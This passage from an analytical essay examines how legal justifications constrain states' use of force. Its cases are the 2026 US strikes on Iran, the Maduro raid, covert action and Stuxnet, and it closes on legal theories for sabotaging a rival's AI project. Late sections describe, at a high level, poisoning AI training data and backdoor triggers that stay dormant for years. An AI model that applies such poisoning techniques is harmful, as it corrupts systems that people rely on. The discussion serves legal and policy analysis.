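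The 2025 legal case did not stop the United States from attacking Iran again in 2026, but this is weaker evidence against entrapment than it seems, because Shea's letter had ruled out almost nothing. In the terms of the earlier toy model, the administration gave the wide reason in 2025, so it had nothing to contradict in 2026. A fairer test would need a letter in which the United States said, for example, that it would use force only if Iran began enriching uranium to weapons grade. The administration's boasts about peace did conflict with a second attack, and it dropped them without much visible difficulty.

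The documents fit the third reading best. Waltz cited Shea's letter as part of the case for the new campaign. Rubinstein's statement went back further, citing what it calls nine earlier letters since 2021, though it lists ten dates. The United States had written those letters about attacks by Iran and its allied militias on Americans in Iraq and Syria. Together, the letters served as a history of a long war. Egan's speech was later reused in a similar way. Old claims of self-defense helped support a wider one, which is close to what Hurd would predict.

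Even so, the earlier letters made the war easier to defend, but that doesn't mean they caused it. Waltz wrote ten days after the first strikes and Rubinstein nearly two months after. Lawyers may have made the same argument privately beforehand, but Finucane reports that a chance to kill the supreme leader determined the timing. He also thinks the raid on Venezuela in January had emboldened Trump. If Finucane is right, the official justification was insincere, and the United States would probably have attacked without the earlier letters.

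### Allies and their bases

Britain's conduct is better evidence that legal reasons can restrain a government. It at first refused to let the United States use its bases. *Use of Fairford for Strikes against Iran* (2026), a briefing by the campaign group Drone Wars, cites a newspaper report of the refusal from 19 February. The strikes went ahead nine days later without the British bases.

Iran then fired missiles and drones at Gulf states, and on 1 March the prime minister, Keir Starmer, allowed American aircraft to use British bases for what the UK Government's *PM statement on Iran* (2026) calls a "specific and limited defensive purpose". The UK Government (2026) also published a summary of its legal position, which was that Britain was acting in the collective self-defense of regional allies that had asked for help. The aircraft could attack missile facilities in Iran "involved in launching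 strikes at regional allies", and the countries Britain was helping to protect were those "not previously involved in the conflict".

On these terms, an American crew flying from RAF Fairford in England could bomb a launcher because it had fired at Kuwait, but not because it had fired at Israel or at American troops. *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026), from the London research institute Chatham House, casts doubt on whether anyone could sort launchers this way during a war. Some launchers had presumably fired at several countries. American pilots might also find it hard to accept that they could protect the Gulf states but not their own forces.

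Lawyers disagreed about how much of this was legal. According to Just Security (2026), shooting down missiles aimed at the Gulf states appeared lawful. The University of Birmingham's *UK Government's legal position on UK's involvement in the Iran crisis* (2026) argues that attacking missile sites inside Iran was "plainly beyond" what self-defense allowed.

Britain kept its official reason but applied it more widely. *Diego Garcia, Hormuz, and all that* (Orakhelashvili, 2026) reports that Britain told the UN on 9 March that it had requests from at least three Gulf states. American B-1 bombers were flying from Fairford by the next day. On 20 March the government extended its permission to cover sites that Iran was using to attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz, as the House of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon's mandate* (2026) records. Ministers justified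 this too as collective self-defense of the region. In mid-April, in a written answer to Parliament titled *Iran*, the junior defense minister Al Carns (2026) still referred to the summary of 1 March and declined to discuss what American aircraft were doing. Nobody outside the two governments could therefore check whether they were keeping to the limits.

Starmer had publicly committed himself, saying that he would never contemplate going to war without a legal basis, and the code of conduct for British ministers requires them to obey international law. The government refused a close ally, angered its president, and then attached conditions to its help. It may also have wanted to stay out of an unpredictable war and used legal advice as a convenient explanation. Starmer left himself some room by saying that Britain would "not join offensive action now", as quoted in Just Security's *The United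 Kingdom's Use of Force Against Iran* (2026).

Spain considered the war illegal and restricted military cooperation to avoid complicity in it. A government that has called the whole war unlawful does not have to decide which launchers its help may be used against, but it cannot gradually widen that help without appearing to change its mind. Trump threatened Spain with sanctions, and the EU declared its solidarity with Spain. Italy later rejected the war's legality too, and France criticized the war while blaming Iran for the wider escalation. Gulf states with American bases insisted that they had not allowed attacks on Iran from their territory. None of this stopped the campaign, but it limited where the United States could fly from and what help it could ask for.

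### What did the mild reactions mean?

Most Western governments did not go as far as Spain. Canada and Australia supported the operation within hours, although Canada was defending the international legal order by the end of the first week. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said classifying the events under international law would have "relatively little effect", and that this was not the time to lecture allies. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said law was not the only framework to apply. Belgium's foreign minister, Maxime Prévot, admitted that the operation did not comply with the norms but called it justified for global security.

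Shany and Cohen think these statements reflect both fear of Trump and a loss of confidence among governments that the law can deal with the worst threats, especially when the Security Council does nothing. Some governments may be returning to the idea, familiar from Kosovo, that a war can be illegal but legitimate, in this case because Iran had killed many thousands of protesters in January 2026. Others may be reviving an older right of self-preservation, under which a state facing destruction need not wait for an attack to become imminent. Shany and Cohen consider both ideas open to abuse and want international institutions to deal with such threats earlier. They are somewhat reassured that Israel and the United States gave legal reasons at all.

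Shany and Cohen's critics reject this argument in *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (Just Security, 2026). They argue that a state that breaks a rule in order to change it has to propose a new rule for everyone. Neither attacker did so, or asked the Security Council or the General Assembly for support. The critics conclude that the two governments simply think the law should not apply to them, and that allies kept quiet because they were too weak to challenge Washington or liked the likely result. Shany and Cohen had questioned whether states that condemned the attack were applying legal principle, and the critics ask why anyone should then presume good faith in those that excused it.

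The critics have the better legal argument, because a new custom forms only if other states share the view behind it. Merz and Berendsen avoided the legal question, Prévot conceded that the operation broke the rules, and none of the three endorsed the theory of an ongoing conflict. Shany and Cohen may still be right about the mood. Prévot's statement is almost exactly what they mean by "illegal but legitimate", and fear of Washington does not explain why a minister would volunteer that the operation broke the rules.

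One way to separate the two explanations is to see how the same governments treat other states. If they have lost faith in the rule itself, they should be lenient with everyone. On 11 March the Security Council demanded by thirteen votes to none that Iran stop attacking its neighbors, and did not mention the attack of 28 February. The United States could have vetoed any criticism of itself, so the text is weak evidence of what the other members thought of the American case. But those who voted for it were still willing to hold Iran to the ban on force.

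## Can a state avoid the constraint by staying silent or acting in secret?

Critics can hold a government only to a reason it has given. To avoid giving one, a government can attack openly without offering a legal justification, or it can hide its role in the attack.

The United States came close to staying silent about its operation in Venezuela on 3 January 2026, which took place between its two letters to the Security Council about Iran. American aircraft bombed Venezuela's air defenses while troops seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, in Caracas and then took them to New York to face drug charges. Venezuela's interior minister said at least 100 people died, according to Just Security's *U.S. Allies and Adversaries’ Reactions to Operation Absolute Resolve to Capture Maduro*.

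### An arrest with bombers

At the Security Council two days later, the American ambassador, Michael Waltz, called the raid "a law enforcement operation" and denied there was a war against Venezuela. He added that Maduro had been an illegitimate president and not a head of state. The American indictment of Maduro gave American troops no right to arrest him in Caracas. South Africa's delegate pointed out at the same meeting that a state may not enforce its own law on another state's territory without consent.

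Waltz had come closer to a legal defense the day before. Penley (2026), in *UN Ambassador Waltz defends US capture of Maduro*, quotes him reminding television viewers that Article 51 gives nations a right of self-defense. When the United States invaded Panama in 1989 and captured its ruler, Manuel Noriega, it formally claimed self-defense and said that Panama's elected leaders welcomed the invasion. In 2026 some officials saw no need for law. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Life and Death of the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (2026) quotes Stephen Miller, Trump's deputy chief of staff, saying that the world "is governed by force".

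### What the government's lawyers declined to decide

The administration did have a long legal opinion. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice binds the rest of the executive branch, had finished it on 23 December. JURIST's *US Justice Department discloses internal memorandum on capture of Maduro* (2026) names Elliot Gaiser, an assistant attorney general, as its author. The department released a heavily redacted version in January.

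The White House asked whether the president could order the military to help arrest Maduro, according to WTOP's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026). Under the Office of Legal Counsel's own test, a president may use force without Congress if it serves the national interest and falls short of "war in the constitutional sense", which depends on the nature, scope and duration of the fighting. Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Theory of Constitutional War Powers* explains that the lawyers fitted the raid to this test by relying on two precedents without applying the limits of either. The office had approved sending troops to Haiti in 1994 partly because no bombing would come first, and bombing Libya in 2011 partly because no ground troops would follow. The plan for Caracas included both bombing and ground troops.

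They called the risk of a wider war the hardest part of the analysis. Officials had assured them that there was no contingency plan for heavy American losses or for unrest in Venezuela, and they concluded from this that no war was planned. Earlier opinions had treated careful planning as a sign that an operation would stay small. A Lawfare essay calls one of the opinion's arguments "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

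The lawyers accepted that the raid would be an armed conflict under international law, but said they had reached no definitive conclusion about how that law applied to it. They thought they didn't need one because international law "does not restrict the President as a matter of domestic law" in an extraordinary rendition, the seizure of a suspect abroad outside normal legal procedures. Khachatryan's *Illegality without Consequences?* connects this position to a 1989 opinion by the office. The objection is that a state may not cite its own law to excuse breaking a treaty.

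The opinion also damaged the one international legal argument Waltz had tried. It stated that military commanders had not described Maduro's actions as a direct or imminent threat to American forces, and that Venezuela had a right of self-defense too. Anyone in the government who now wants to defend the raid under Article 51 has to explain those statements. The administration had avoided making an international legal argument, but it had published something critics could quote.

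### Is no argument worse than a bad one?

Duroy and Trenta (2026), in *Hypocrisy Implies a Moral Code*, argue that giving no justification may do more harm than giving a dishonest one. A government that stretches the law concedes that the law applies to it, which is close to what the International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua*. Other governments, courts and campaigners can then attack the argument, as they did for years when American lawyers redefined torture after 2001. Duroy and Trenta think that silence gives critics nothing to rebut, weakens the expectation that powerful states will follow the rules, and makes it easier for other governments to stop explaining themselves.

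To justify invading Iraq in 2003, the United States and Britain argued that an old Security Council authorization to use force had revived. It was a bad argument, but France, Germany and other governments opposed the war partly on legal grounds, and the ban on force survived. After the Caracas raid, by contrast, the European Union said that the Charter must be upheld without saying who had broken it. In a comparison on Völkerrechtsblog, Rouven Diekjobst found that the most common reaction was apparent indifference.

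There is a respectable case that publicly justifying a violation can do more harm than staying silent or hiding it. In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, wrote that an unconstitutional military order lasts no longer than the emergency, whereas a judicial opinion defending it leaves behind a principle that lies about "like a loaded weapon". The history of the "unwilling or unable" doctrine supports Jackson's argument, since Russia and Turkey could make similar arguments for their own attacks. Perina's *Black Holes and Open Secrets* (2015) suggests that a hidden violation may harm a rule less than an open one because it cannot serve as a precedent, though it also says that conduct nobody acknowledges makes people doubt whether the rule is binding.

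Duroy and Trenta overstate their case when they say that silence cannot be challenged. Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Chile condemned the raid without waiting for an American legal justification, because the Charter forbids the act whatever the attacker says about it. Fear of Trump and dislike of Maduro may also explain the mild European statements better than the lack of an argument to answer. Duroy and Trenta don't name a government that has copied the American silence, though they were writing less than four weeks after the raid.

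But Jackson's point doesn't help the administration much either, because the administration was not really silent. A government that has indicted a foreign politician could repeat what Waltz said about law enforcement almost word for word. Noel Dorr asked about Osiraq whether the other side could use the same reason, and that question is just as awkward for a justification based on an arrest warrant.

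Critics did lose a legal argument that they could have compared with the next American attack. Silence adds a third option to the earlier toy model, beside the narrow and the wide reason. A government that stays silent gets less acceptance now, but has no stated reason to contradict later.

### What Washington gained by not arguing

Better arguments were available. Bloomberg Government's *Trump OLC’s Punt on the Global Legal Case for Venezuela Matters* suggests adapting the "unwilling or unable" doctrine to drug gangs that Maduro allegedly backed, and adds that stating a case could have given allies a position to support. Kontorovich (2026), in *Was Trump’s Maduro Operation Illegal?*, argues that an attack does not violate a country's sovereignty if its government consents, and notes that the United States had recognized Edmundo González, the opposition's candidate in the disputed 2024 election.

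Claiming González's consent would have caused trouble within hours, because Trump chose to deal with Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's vice-president, and did not put González in power. A government that had just claimed González's permission to bomb Caracas would have struggled to explain that choice. Without that claim, Washington remained free to choose its Venezuelan partner. This is a real advantage of saying little, though nobody has shown that officials stayed quiet for this reason.

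The administration did not stay silent when it attacked Iran eight weeks later. Within two weeks, it reported to the Security Council that it was acting in self-defense. But Just Security noted around the start of the Iran war that Washington had still not tried to justify the Venezuela raid under international law.

The US government has had to give legal reasons in court, however. Maduro claims immunity as a head of state. Prosecutors reply that the United States has not recognized him as president since January 2019 and that only the executive branch can decide whom to recognize (Torres 2026, *New York Prosecutors Strengthen Case Against Nicolás Maduro*). The hearing is due on 17 December 2026. Dodge (2026), in *U.S. Government Responds to Maduro’s Immunity Arguments*, thinks Maduro's motion will be hard to win. The prosecutors' arguments explain why a court may try someone American troops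 brought back, but not what entitled those troops to enter Caracas.

Congress also received explanations. Two Republican senators helped advance a resolution against further hostilities in Venezuela, then reversed themselves under pressure from Trump, after assurances that no American troops remained in the country. A court can rule against a government that will not explain itself, and senators can withhold their votes, but the Security Council has no similar leverage over a permanent member, which can veto its resolutions.

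### Secrecy as a substitute for a legal excuse

A government can also conceal that it acted. Secrecy does not make an unlawful act lawful, as *Pragmatism and Principle* argues, but it may change the politics. The political scientist Michael Poznansky thinks this effect explains much of American behavior in the Cold War.

Poznansky (2020), in *The United Nations and the Accidental Rise of Covert Intervention*, starts from a change in how the United States overthrew governments in Latin America. Before the mid-1930s it intervened there openly and often, and publicly claimed a right to do so. The UN Charter banned such interventions in 1945, and the OAS charter soon did the same. During the Cold War the United States pursued regime change in the region openly three times (in the Dominican Republic, Grenada and Panama) and covertly eighteen times.

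Poznansky argues that open intervention had become a visible breach of treaties the United States had signed. Officials worried that a breach would make other American commitments less believable, look hypocritical, and weaken the country's moral authority. They intervened openly if they could find a legal excuse, such as self-defense or a request from a regional body, and otherwise used the CIA.

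The argument relies mainly on four cases. US officials sent troops to the Dominican Republic in 1965 and Grenada in 1983, where they could cite the safety of Americans and the support of international organizations. They acted in secret in Cuba in 1960–61 and Chile in 1970–73, where they had no comparable excuse. The excuse evidently did not have to convince many governments, since the UN General Assembly condemned the invasion of Grenada by 108 votes to 9.

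In the Cuban documents, officials discuss their treaty obligations unusually directly. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, wrote in February 1960 that the United States could seize Cuba by force, but that this would prove it was unwilling to keep its treaties when they conflicted with its interests. President Dwight Eisenhower complained that without the OAS and its dislike of intervention, the government would already be thinking of building up forces at Guantánamo. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that admitting involvement meant admitting that the United States had violated the UN and OAS charters. These men were not writing for the public, so they had less reason to pretend to care about treaties.

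Secrecy then affected the operation itself. On 12 April 1961 Kennedy said publicly that American armed forces would not intervene in Cuba under any conditions. Three days later Cuban exiles in disguised American bombers attacked Castro's airfields. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the UN, who had not been told the truth, assured delegates that the pilots were defectors from Castro's own air force. Reporters soon found inconsistencies in the story. On the evening of 16 April Kennedy canceled a second round of strikes, planned for dawn on the day of the Bay of Pigs landing, because they would have exposed the American role. Castro's surviving planes sank two of the exiles' supply ships. When the invasion began to fail, Burke wanted to use the navy's jets, but Kennedy allowed only a brief flight by unmarked aircraft that were not to attack.

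This case comes closer than most to the standard of evidence set out for Osiraq. Kennedy wanted the invasion to succeed, had the aircraft to help it, and held back at least partly because of what the government had told the world, though that was a promise and a false denial rather than a legal argument. He also feared that open American fighting in Cuba would lead the Soviet Union to move against West Berlin, and that fear alone might have been enough to stop him.

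### How much is a government willing to pay for secrecy?

Covert American attempts at regime change usually failed. Erica De Bruin, reviewing Poznansky's book for the Modern War Institute, cites a count of 64 covert and 6 overt attempts between 1947 and 1989. Fewer than 40 percent of the covert ones installed a new government.

That failure rate can be used to measure the constraint. Suppose that replacing a hostile government is worth 10 to a state, and that an open invasion would succeed 90 percent of the time and a covert operation 40 percent. (Apart from the 40 percent, the numbers are invented.) Choosing secrecy lowers the state's expected benefit from 9 to 4, a loss of 5. If the covert operation saves 2 in money and soldiers' lives, the state is still 3 worse off. A rational government would accept this only if it expected the other damage from an open attack to be at least 3.

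We can't tell from the calculation what kind of damage that was. Poznansky thinks it was mostly to America's credibility and moral standing. De Bruin finds the archival evidence persuasive but points out that both overt cases were large invasions, of 21,000 and 8,000 troops. The government may have acted openly because it thought more was at stake, or because nobody can hide an operation of that size.

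### Secrecy as a way to keep a war small

Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that states intervene secretly because they fear escalation. If an intervention becomes public, people in a rival state may demand a response that their leaders would prefer not to make. Keeping the intervention "backstage", in Carson's term, lets both governments avoid that pressure. The rival can also infer from the secrecy that the intervening state wants to keep the war limited.

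An intervention can stay secret from the public even when the enemy knows about it. Carson finds that other major powers almost always detect covert interventions. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots flew jets with Chinese and North Korean markings against American aircraft, and American officials knew this and helped keep it quiet. According to a Lawfare review of Carson's book, the secret lasted until intelligence documents came out about half a century later.

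The Korean case is hard to explain if states keep secrets mainly to avoid looking hypocritical. The Soviet Union presented itself as a bystander, and the United States had proof of the lie that would have been valuable propaganda. But the United States kept the secret because it cared more about keeping the war limited. Carson's theory explains why a victim would keep its attacker's secret, which Poznansky's theory is not meant to explain.

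Poznansky's legal explanation does better on Latin America, where a small country could do little to escalate and the Soviet Union was far away. According to the summary of his *In the Shadow of International Law*, it outperformed escalation control, domestic politics and nationalism. But Poznansky chose the region partly because escalation was unlikely there, and Carson studied wars in which rival powers were already involved, so each theory has had its best results where the other should be weakest. De Bruin adds a possibility between the two, that presidents kept operations secret because a public failure would have led to demands at home to send in more force.

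### A worm and a reactor

Two attacks on nuclear programs are useful cases for examining what attackers gained by saying nothing. In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that the IAEA later judged was very likely a nuclear reactor. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by changing their speed while showing operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built the worm together, but neither government has formally acknowledged this.

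| Attack | What the attacker said at the time | What came out later | Security Council's response to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osiraq, 1981 | Admitted it and claimed self-defense | Little that mattered to the legal case | Unanimous condemnation |
| Syrian reactor, 2007 | Nothing official | American briefing in 2008, Israeli admission in 2018 | None |
| Stuxnet, discovered 2010 | Nothing | Press reports from 2012 | None |
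| Caracas, 2026 | Admitted it and called it law enforcement | The Justice Department's opinion | A debate without a resolution |

Israel's silence in 2007 fits Carson's theory well. President George W. Bush wrote in a memoir that the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, wanted total secrecy to avoid pushing Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, into retaliating. Israel's silence allowed Assad to pretend that little had happened, which he did. Syria complained that Israeli planes had entered its airspace and dropped munitions, and Syria then cleared the site. Assad had another motive for keeping quiet, because Syria had been obliged to tell inspectors about any reactor it was building.

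The Security Council had condemned Israel unanimously for bombing Osiraq, but took no action over the strike in Syria. Israel's silence probably contributed to this, since it had sent no letter and claimed no right for others to reject. But the targets also differed. Inspectors had known about Osiraq, whereas Syria had hidden its reactor, and few Arab governments wanted to defend Assad. In 2011 the IAEA's board reported Syria, not Israel, to the Council.

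Later disclosure did Israel very little harm. American officials described the raid publicly in April 2008, and Syria still did not retaliate. By the time Israel admitted the raid, in March 2018, Syria was deep in a civil war and Islamic State had held the area around the site for several years, which made the raid look prudent. Israeli ministers presented it as a warning to Iran. Israel had withheld its public reason for more than ten years and gave it when it was useful as a threat and unlikely to provoke anyone.

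Stuxnet is better evidence that a government feared setting a precedent. The *Times* reported that President Barack Obama repeatedly worried that admitting to using cyberweapons would help other countries, terrorists or hackers justify their own attacks. He still continued and expanded the program. The worry appears to have affected what the government was willing to say but not what it did, much as a similar worry did among Kennedy's lawyers in 1962.

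Because no state claimed the Stuxnet operation, no government had to defend a position on whether the worm was an armed attack. In 2013 a group of international lawyers convened by a NATO-affiliated center in Estonia agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force but split over whether it was serious enough to be an armed attack. That question would matter just as much for covert sabotage of an AI project.

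Keeping the secret created its own problems. The Justice Department investigated who had told the press, and the *Washington Post* reported in 2015 that the case had stalled because a trial might force the government to confirm the operation. James Cartwright, a retired general, eventually pleaded guilty to lying to investigators, and Obama pardoned him. The United States also could not use Stuxnet to tell others which targets it considered legitimate or where it would stop, because it could not acknowledge the operation.

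### What happens when secrets leak

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Martha Finnemore argued in *The End of Hypocrisy* (2013) that governments were losing the ability to keep such secrets. They held that American power depended partly on other countries accepting rules that Washington promoted but regularly broke. Allies often knew or suspected this but found it convenient to ignore. Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden then leaked large numbers of official documents. Farrell and Finnemore thought the leaks did damage mainly because, once newspapers had published the documents, allied leaders could no longer claim not to know, and their own voters expected them to object.

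Their main example was hacking. American officials were publicly criticizing Chinese cyberattacks in 2013 when Snowden's documents described extensive American hacking, including of targets in China. That year, Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, put off a state visit to Washington over American spying. In January 2014 Obama promised not to monitor the leaders of close allies unless there was a compelling national security reason, so exposure led to at least some stated restraint.

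But Washington kept criticizing China by distinguishing spying for national security, which it said all states did, from stealing trade secrets to help companies. In September 2015 China promised not to steal trade secrets for that purpose. Washington's claim that the new case was different is a kind of defense that Morse and Pratt found hard to rebut, and it worked well enough even after one of the largest leaks in American history.

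Leaks should also do less damage to a government that never publicly endorsed the rule it broke, or no longer does. Trump told reporters in October 2025 that he had authorized covert CIA operations in Venezuela, so a leak could no longer embarrass him by revealing the authorization. BBC's *How CIA deployment gives Trump no 'limitations' on Venezuela action* calls the admission highly unusual.

### Is avoiding a reason a sign that reasons bind?

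A government that works to avoid explaining itself probably expects the explanation to harm it. Whether this is evidence for entrapment depends on what the government gave up to avoid explaining, and why. Kennedy gave up air strikes that might have helped the invasion, and officials had written beforehand that an open attack would discredit American treaty commitments. Olmert hid the Syrian raid mainly to prevent a war, so his secrecy is weak evidence about the force of legal reasons. In the Caracas case, the administration gave up nothing by keeping its legal argument thin, and may have thought that a better one would make no difference.

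Even in the Cuban case, the constraint changed Kennedy's method more than his aim, since he still tried to overthrow Castro. People in the countries where Washington intervened covertly might not have considered the secrecy much of an improvement. A rule that leads states to attack in secret limits the size of their attacks, because some operations are too big to hide. But secrecy also makes attacks harder to debate beforehand, and De Bruin, describing Poznansky's findings, notes that it leads governments to take risks they would avoid if they had to answer for the result.

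Poznansky's theory implies that an administration with no good legal excuse for removing Maduro should have done it covertly, through the CIA. Instead, the administration sent more than 150 military aircraft and announced the result the same morning. De Bruin had predicted that open regime change would carry fewer penalties, and so become more common, if the international order the US had helped build decayed.

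## What legal reasons could a state give for sabotaging a rival's AI project?

A government that wants to stop another country's AI project could sabotage it in secret, as the states behind Stuxnet did. But some strategists want governments to threaten such sabotage openly, because a threat can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. Other governments would then want to know what legal right the threatening state has to carry out the sabotage.

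### The proposal to threaten sabotage

The best-known version of the idea is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a country that alone built superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might dominate every other country or might lose control of the AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any such attempt before it succeeds. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that nuclear powers threaten.

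Under MAIM, sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would start with espionage to find out how far its rival had got. Its agents or hackers could then secretly spoil training runs, the long computations that produce a new AI model. If that failed, it could attack more visibly, for example by disabling the power plants or cooling systems that data centers depend on, and then bomb the data centers. The last step would be wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

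MAIM is partly a forecast of what frightened governments would do anyway, and partly advice to act in a more orderly way by telling rivals in advance what would provoke each step. The forecast needs no legal basis, but a government that follows the advice has to announce a policy, which its lawyers will have to defend.

Hendrycks and colleagues give strategic reasons for these steps and do not test the attacks against the UN Charter. Their phrase "preventive sabotage" would worry a lawyer, because preventive self-defense is the kind of self-defense with the least legal support. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, come closer to a legal argument. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, had objected that threatening to sabotage AI development is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this confuses self-defense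 with aggression, since the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one. They say other states could treat a bid for such dominance as an act of war, and that threatening sabotage could be a proportionate response.

They also accept that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, and predict that norms will change as governments understand the danger. They may be right, but a government that wanted to act now would need an argument based on current law.

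By early December 2026, no government appeared to have published a legal theory for sabotaging a rival's AI project. In August, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the American think tank CNAS, advised the US government to run a scenario exercise on keeping China from building artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match humans at a wide variety of tasks. Officials would work out when and how to intervene. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presented this as a call to consider attacking Chinese data centers. The recommendation itself is about preparation and doesn't address what the law allows.

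So the five reasons below are ones that a government's lawyers might choose, and no state has yet adopted any of them for this purpose. (The target's consent or a Security Council resolution would also make an attack lawful, but the United States and China would refuse the first and veto the second.)

### Sabotage that breaks no rule

A state could say that its sabotage was too limited to be illegal. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, considered this argument in the *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point. They asked whether the United States could lawfully slow China's AI research by data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from so that the model gives bad results).

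Corn and Jensen think poisoning the data is unlikely to count as a use of force, so the United States would not have to claim self-defense. It would still have to avoid unlawful intervention, which the International Court of Justice has defined as coercion over matters a state is entitled to decide for itself. To judge whether an operation is coercive, Corn and Jensen look mainly at its intended result. If American officials corrupted the data to dictate what China did, or to take away a choice that belonged to China, the operation might be unlawful intervention. The source of the data and its importance to Chinese AI development also matter. Corn and Jensen conclude that a carefully designed operation might break neither rule, though they say they are not recommending one.

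To rely on this reason, a state would have to show that its operation did not wreck equipment, injure anyone or force a decision on a government. That may be hard to guarantee, because the same public data may be used to train models in several countries, and engineers may later use a poisoned model in a hospital or a power grid.

The argument also fits badly with deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use limited sabotage to communicate growing discomfort and show they are willing to go further. But damaging a government's project to change that government's policy looks a lot like coercion. A state that spoiled a training run and never mentioned it would have a better legal defense, but its rival might blame the failure on bad luck and start again.

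Many states also recognize a separate duty to respect one another's sovereignty, but disagree about what it forbids on computer networks. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts their positions into three groups. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorized access to systems on another state's territory is unlawful, which on its face covers even espionage, the lowest step of the MAIM ladder. Most Western states require physical damage, a loss of function, or interference with the work of government. Britain does not accept that the rule exists yet, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position. An American official could therefore defend data poisoning more easily than a French one.

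Poisoning is a difficult case for states that require a harmful effect, because it breaks nothing physical and a poisoned model can behave normally until it meets a particular trigger, perhaps years later. Kurosaki cites researchers who showed that an attacker could have corrupted parts of the data behind major models for $60. Governments may be making their data centers easier to protect by giving them a special status. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (2026) notes that Britain designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and suggests that such labels may affect how the duty to respect sovereignty applies.

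### A response to an earlier wrong

If the sabotage does break a rule, the state could say that its rival broke one first. International lawyers call this a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act by which an injured state tries to make another state stop breaking the law. The usual conditions are in the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility. A countermeasure may not involve force, must be proportionate to the injury, and should be reversible as far as possible. Before acting, the injured state should normally demand that the other state comply and should offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.

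A government that relied on this reason would have to name the wrong and show that the rival state, not just a private company, was responsible for it and that the sabotage aimed to end it. The sabotage would also have to be proportionate to the wrong. If the rival's spies had copied data from one laboratory, disabling the whole country's computing network for a year would be out of proportion.

The main objection is that building a powerful AI model usually wrongs no one. Corn and Jensen conclude that Chinese AI research is usually not an unlawful intervention in American affairs, so the United States usually lacks that ground for countermeasures. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, finds that international law regulates peacetime military preparations inadequately, particularly those involving disruptive technologies. A state can therefore do much research that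 alarms its rivals without breaking any rule they could cite.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international human rights law obliges states to regulate the existential threat from AI and to cooperate against it. A government that let its companies race toward superintelligence without safeguards might then be in breach, but so might a state in the same race. And if governments owe this duty to the world as a whole, the law is unsettled on whether a state that has suffered no special injury may take countermeasures to enforce it.

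Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, is a more familiar wrong. If a rival's spies did this, the victim state could treat the theft as a breach of sovereignty and disrupt the rival's project in response. Kurosaki points out that Britain would struggle to do so, because it has declined to accept the rule the rival would have broken. It would have to rely on retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful steps such as sanctions or expelling diplomats, or plead necessity. Any victim state would also have trouble explaining how the sabotage was meant to put things right, since nobody can take back stolen weights or easily check that the thief has deleted them.

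A treaty could give a state a much clearer violation to cite. No such treaty is in force, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, have drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and monitored those above 10<sup>22</sup>. A member that secretly exceeded the limit would break a measurable promise to all the others.

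### Self-defense before an attack

Countermeasures cannot include bombs, so a state that wanted to destroy a data center would probably claim anticipatory self-defense, and would have to show that an armed attack was imminent.

To show that a rival's AI project threatens an imminent attack, a state would need evidence that the project is close to success, that the finished system would give the rival the means to attack, and that the rival intends to use it that way. Hendrycks and Khoja only partly address intention. They argue that no state could trust a rival that had superintelligence to itself, and that Russia, for instance, would not be reassured by American promises to use it peacefully. This explains why Russia would be afraid, but a state can reasonably fear a rival that is not about to attack it. Corn and Jensen consider it extremely unlikely that China's AI development would amount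 to an imminent armed attack.

The timing also complicates a claim of self-defense. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw a red line at "intelligence recursion", when AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next. They say most projections have this process taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. That helps deterrence but weakens the claim of self-defense, because a state with months to spare could still negotiate or ask for inspections. David Abecassis, one of their critics, has argued that recursion might take only days or weeks. If so, the danger would be easier to call imminent, but the state might not notice it in time to act.

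A government could answer with the wider, contextual reading of imminence and argue that its last chance to act comes early, because sabotage might no longer work once the rival had moved its chips underground or finished a system that could defend itself. On that reading, the state would still need evidence of a coming attack, as well as evidence that the opportunity to act was closing.

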